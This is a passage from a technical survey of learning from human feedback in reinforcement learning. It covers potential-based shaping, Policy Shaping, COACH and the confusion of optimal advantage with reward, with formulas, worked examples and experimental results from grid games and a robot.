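- It can recalculate both terms of every stored reward with the current potential. The terms cancel again, as with a fixed potential, but the critic has to adjust after each revision.
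- It can hold the potential fixed for a while and empty the buffer before changing it, which wastes experience.

Recalculating only the potential of the state the agent entered is an error. In the example above, this would give 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.2 ≈ 0.20, which matches neither the old potential nor the new one, so the terms no longer cancel.

Müller and Kudenko recalculate the stored shaping rewards after each revision. Bahrpeyma notes that their description leaves unclear whether they update both terms, and therefore treats their claim of policy invariance as unverified. The most natural reading is that they do, because their shaping formula uses a single potential for both states. If so, the theorem that applies to each stage is the original one for fixed potentials, not the dynamic one they cite. The agent then works through a series of shaped tasks that all have the same best policies, although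 its value estimates are out of date for a while after each change. Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that these frequent changes may hinder convergence.

Recalculating the rewards makes the whole buffer match the final potential as soon as a live teacher stops. If the program kept the old rewards in a buffer of 200,000 transitions, some would stay there for another 200,000 steps. Sarsa without a replay buffer avoids the problem, but it uses each experience only once. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares these options, so it isn't clear how much old rewards slow learning in practice.

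## Reading feedback as a verdict on the agent's behaviour

A trainer who says "right" doesn't say how many points the action was worth, so every method that turns the word into a reward or a potential has to make up a number. The agent then adds that number to rewards from the environment. The strongest objection is to this addition, because "right" is a claim about one choice in one situation. On this view, a program should use approvals only to work out which action to take, and shouldn't sum them over time, even with a potential to cancel them.

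### Labels as evidence

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat each approval or disapproval as evidence about which action is best. They assume that the trainer knows the right answer, but that a label reaches the agent correctly only with probability C, the trainer's reliability. Before any labels arrive, an action is as likely to be right as wrong. Each approval multiplies the odds by C/(1−C), and each disapproval divides them by the same amount. If Δ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals, the probability that the action is right is

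C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8, one approval gives a probability of 0.8 and two give 0.94. Ten approvals and eight disapprovals also give 0.94, because only the difference matters. At C = 0.5 the labels are random, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many arrive.

If only one action in a state can be best, praise for one action is also evidence against the others. Griffith and colleagues therefore multiply C^Δ for the action by (1−C)^Δ for each alternative, and rescale the results so they add to 1.

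The agent also learns from environment reward, using Bayesian Q-learning. To estimate how likely each action is to be the best, it repeatedly draws a plausible value for every action and counts how often each one has the highest value. It then multiplies these probabilities by the ones from the trainer's feedback and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose experience gives left 0.6 and right 0.4, and the trainer has approved right once, which gives left 0.2 and right 0.8. The products are 0.12 and 0.32, so the agent goes right with a probability of about 0.73.

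A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that counting labels into Δ still converts feedback into values. Δ is indeed a value, but it is never part of a return, so the agent can't increase its return by repeating a loop of actions to collect approval.

### Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues compared Policy Shaping with action biasing, control sharing and adding feedback to the reward. They used Pac-Man on a 5 × 5 grid with one ghost and Frogger on a 4 × 4 grid with two cars. A program simulated the trainer, using a table in which a person had marked the best action for every state. Where several actions were equally good, the researchers penalised all but one by 10 so that the games satisfied Policy Shaping's assumption of a single best action.

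The experiments used four kinds of feedback. Ideal feedback followed every action and was always correct. Rare feedback was also always correct, but followed only 10% of actions. Unreliable feedback followed every action, but was correct only 55% of the time. Moderate feedback followed half the actions and was correct 80% of the time. Each score is the total reward over 300 episodes minus the total for Bayesian Q-learning alone, as a share of the maximum possible reward.

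| Game and feedback | Policy Shaping | Action biasing | Control sharing | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, ideal | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Pac-Man, rare | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Pac-Man, unreliable | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| Pac-Man, moderate | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| Frogger, ideal | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Frogger, rare | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
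| Frogger, unreliable | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Frogger, moderate | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Policy Shaping had the best average in six of the eight cases and never did noticeably worse than learning without feedback. The added reward also produced the expected loops. In Frogger, the agent could get stuck in an endless loop whenever a label was worth more than 1 point, so Griffith and colleagues set the label's value to 1. In Pac-Man they kept the value at 100, and the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring cells until the approaching ghost forced it to leave.

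The comparison favours Policy Shaping in one respect, because it received the true value of C in every case, while the researchers tuned the other methods for ideal feedback and did not retune them. When they varied the weight of action biasing under unreliable feedback, a weight of zero worked best, so part of the −0.33 comes from a setting that no longer suited the trainer. Griffith and colleagues reply that C has the advantage of describing only the trainer, whereas the other methods' settings also depend on the game. In a larger version of Frogger, with 33,360 states, Policy Shaping still helped with its one setting unchanged, and the other three methods had almost no effect.

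But a user has to guess C. When the true value was 0.8, a guess of 0.55 eliminated nearly all the benefit. A guess of 1 sped up learning in these games, though Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can worsen the final policy when feedback is rare.

None of the rival methods used a potential, so the results are evidence against added reward, not against potential-based shaping. The experiments also had no live trainer. When Krening and Feigh had people train a Policy Shaping agent, the trainers could use their own words, and software trained on film reviews classified their remarks as positive or negative. In such a system, C has to account for the software's mistakes as well as the person's.

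### Praise for getting better

Policy Shaping assumes that an action in a given state always deserves the same label. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people give feedback this way in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to cross a grid as fast as possible without stepping on green cells. Participants learned beforehand whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. Bad dogs walked through the green cells, alright dogs avoided them by a needlessly long route, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels for responses such as treats and scolding.

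The dog didn't really learn. In the first two episodes it behaved badly, alright or well, depending on the group, and in the third every dog took the alright route. All participants therefore judged the same first step of the third episode, and only the dog's past behaviour differed. On average, they gave that step 9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The scores for the bad dogs differed significantly from those of each other group.

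MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles an advantage, meaning how much better or worse an action is than what the agent's current policy π would do:

A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

V^π(s) is the agent's expected return from s under policy π. Suppose pushing is worth 10, pulling 8 and waiting 5. If the agent nearly always waits, V is about 5 and pulling has an advantage of about 3. Once it nearly always pushes, V is about 10 and pulling has an advantage of about −2. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage praises pulling as an improvement at first and later punishes it as a lapse. Praise for pushing also shrinks to zero as pushing becomes routine, so the trainer can stop giving feedback without the agent forgetting what it learned.

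The study shows convincingly that feedback depends on the agent's policy, but its results fit the advantage less well. When an alright dog repeats its usual route, it is doing what its policy would do, so the step has an advantage of zero. People gave this an average of −18.3, which was lower than when a good dog got worse, although that difference wasn't significant. They may have been punishing a lack of progress.

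### Changing the policy directly

The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is called COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". In the actor-critic methods of the previous section, the actor learns from δ, the critic's estimate of how much better a step went than expected. COACH drops the critic and puts the trainer's feedback f in that place:

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

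Here θ stands for the numbers that define the policy, and ∇π(s,a) is the change in them that most increases the probability of action a in state s. Praise moves θ in that direction, and punishment moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(s,a) stops common actions from being favoured merely because the agent takes them more often.

If f equals A^π on average, this is a standard policy-gradient method, which converges to a local optimum. The same holds if f averages Q^π(s,a) minus any quantity that is the same for every action in the state, so a trainer who is equally harsh about every action in a state, as the dog trainers perhaps were, doesn't bias the update. But people rarely give feedback in exact proportion to an advantage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to deep networks, accepts only −1, 0 or 1 and treats the signal as a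 guide to the direction of the update. The convergence argument doesn't directly cover feedback that leaves out the size of the advantage.

For live use, COACH assigns feedback to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier and passes some of it further back through an eligibility trace. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant called E-COACH converges when the feedback equals the advantage A^π. The proof uses the fact that an agent's later actions have an average advantage of zero under its own policy, so the feedback on them that the trace passes back cancels on average.

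MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose among five actions every 33 milliseconds. The trainer could send −1, +1 or +4 as feedback. With −1 or +1, a decision made one second earlier received about a fifth of full credit. With +4, a decision made a minute earlier still received about 83%, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence of actions at once.

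The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. For one of them, the trainer taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lure it to a cylinder, and then gave +4 for the whole approach. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball to lead it. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at this one and at another that combined separately taught parts.

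TAMER also lost behaviour it had already learned. In one test, the trainer rewarded the robot's staying still with many quick presses, which added up to a large signal, and later with a single press. The robot then drove off, because TAMER treated the single press as a lower estimate of the value of staying, which made the estimate for moving forward the higher of the two. In COACH, by contrast, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

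These trials demonstrate the method but don't measure how well it works for other trainers. The only trainer was a co-author who knew which signals COACH could use, and the paper gives no success rates. COACH also used the long trace while TAMER didn't, so the failure of the lure doesn't isolate the effect of reading feedback as an advantage.

### The advantage is a shaped reward

Potentials and advantages look like rival readings of feedback, but a short derivation connects them. Let the potential be V*, the return that the best policy would collect from each state, which Ng and colleagues recommended as an especially good choice. The shaped reward for one step is

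R + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

Averaged over the possible next states, R + γV*(s′) is Q*(s,a), the value of taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards. The shaped reward is therefore on average

Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = A*(s,a)

The optimal advantage compares an action with the best one available instead of with the agent's current behaviour. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other, so the advantages around a loop of states can never add up to more than zero.

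In the corridor from A through B to the goal, with γ at 0.99 and a reward of 10 for finishing, V* is 9.9 in A and 10 in B. The advantages are

- A to B: 0.99 × 10 − 9.9 = 0
- B to A: 0.99 × 9.9 − 10 = −0.199
- B to G: 10 − 10 = 0

Finishing is worth 0, and shuttling forever is worth −9.9. If a trainer's feedback matched these numbers, the agent could use it as the only reward and would still finish. Adding the feedback to the environment reward would also be safe, because the total would on average equal twice the environment reward plus a potential-based term.

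If trainers' feedback is an optimal advantage, its maximum is zero in every state, which would explain why Method 8's potential had so little effect.

This safety depends on the feedback's zero point. Suppose a friendly trainer adds 0.5 to every step. Finishing is then worth 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about 1, while shuttling is worth −9.9 + 50 = 40.1. A bias of just over 0.1 per step makes shuttling the better choice. The friendly trainer still ranks the actions correctly, though. In B, going to the goal gets 0.5 and turning back gets 0.301, so an agent that takes the action with the higher number, as TAMER does, finishes. The bias also cancels out on average in the plain COACH update, although a long eligibility trace could bring some of it back by crediting an action with the bias in all the feedback that follows.

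Since real feedback seems to follow the current policy, V^π may match it better than V* does. With V^π as the potential, the same algebra turns the shaped reward into A^π. This potential changes as the agent learns, but it depends only on the state, so by Devlin and Kudenko's theorem it can leave the optimal policy unchanged. For the theorem to apply, the trainer would have to judge each step using each state's potential at the time the agent arrived there, which nobody could do deliberately.

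### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Designers can build this mistake into a program without intending to. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that learn from a person choosing the better of two short clips of behaviour. Such systems usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, called its partial return. People may instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one that departs less from the best behaviour. If every move gives a reward of −1, two moves towards a goal and two moves away from it both have a partial return of −2. Their regrets are 0 and 4, because the agent that moved away has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back.

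If people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by partial return, it learns an estimate of A* and uses it as a reward. This is harmless if the estimate is perfect, as in the corridor. But comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the zero point, because adding 0.5 to every step changes both totals equally. The program may therefore learn the friendly trainer's version even from someone without that bias.

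Knox and colleagues tested the consequences in 90 small grid worlds, using comparisons generated by a formula based on regret. In each of 1,080 trials, they compared an agent that maximised the sum of the learned numbers over time with one that took the action with the highest number in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 trials. In 73 of these, the direction of the difference depended, as predicted, on the loop with the highest total learned reward. If that total was above zero, the summing agent avoided finishing, which hurt its performance where finishing was right and helped where it was wrong. If every loop's total was below zero, the agent was biased towards finishing. In the other two trials, the difference was small.

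Clips that continue past the end of an episode reduce the problem, because they include steps whose reward should be zero. In 30 larger grid worlds, using such clips moved the highest learned value in each state closer to zero, but not exactly to zero. Knox and colleagues recommend skipping the conversion and taking the action with the highest learned advantage. They note that developers who fine-tune chat models from human comparisons already do something equivalent, because they treat each reply as a separate choice with no later reward to add.

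### What people's feedback tracks

MacGlashan's participants judged the dog against its earlier behaviour, whereas regret compares behaviour with a fixed ideal. Recent work on live ratings fits a moving standard somewhat better than a fixed one. Ji and Chen assume that a trainer's standard stays roughly constant over five seconds. They turn the ten ratings from each five-second window into comparisons, count differences of less than 5% of the scale as ties, and fit a reward model to the results. With high-quality feedback, agents trained on this model did better than agents whose model predicted the raw scores. Trainers who expect more as the agent improves would produce this result, but so would trainers who are getting tired or losing concentration. The comparisons also don't determine the zero point, as in the grid worlds.

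The way a program asks for feedback also affects the answers people give. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's comparisons follow either partial return or regret. Showing the relevant quantity beside each clip worked for both, and so did training people beforehand. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings. But when people had to apply their training to a new task, they no longer followed one of the two models at all, possibly because they were tired. These participants compared finished clips, so the results may not carry over to someone pressing keys in real time. They still make it less likely that human feedback has one fixed meaning for an algorithm to discover.

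*SP3O* (2026) assumes a model between these two, in which people judge a clip partly by where the policy they are watching would go next. The trainer does not need to know the best possible behaviour, but still needs a fair idea of what the agent would do next. According to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), researchers have paid more attention to how agents learn from feedback than to how people tell whether their feedback has improved a policy. The dog trainers had an easier task because the researchers had told them how good their dog was.

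### When the trainer is wrong

The best argument for potentials is that the environment reward still determines the optimal policy when the trainer is mistaken. Policy Shaping offers this protection only partly. As in PIES, the labels never enter the updates to the action values, so those values still reflect only the environment reward. But the labels keep their full weight when the agent chooses an action.

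Suppose the agent's experience favours pushing by 99 to 1, and a mistaken trainer has approved pulling four times. With C at 0.8, each approval multiplies the odds in favour of pulling by 4, so the labels favour pulling by 256 to 1. Combined with the agent's experience, this makes it pull about 72% of the time and push the rest. Further experience can eventually outweigh any fixed number of labels, but if the trainer keeps adding wrong ones, the agent may never recover. With C set to 1, a single wrong label would rule out pushing.

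Griffith and colleagues argue that enough feedback leads to the best policy for any C other than 0.5, but they treat mistakes as random noise. A person with a misconception makes the same mistake in the same state every time.

COACH uses no environment reward. It aims for whatever behaviour the trainer has in mind, so unlike a potential, it can teach a task that has no reward function. MacGlashan and colleagues expect environment reward to be easy to add, but left this for later work. The simplest way would be to let the actor learn from δ + f. This amounts to adding the feedback to the reward, so if a trainer favoured the wrong action strongly enough, the agent would still prefer that action however long it learned. Fading f to zero would prevent this, but would put late trainers at the same disadvantage as in PIES.
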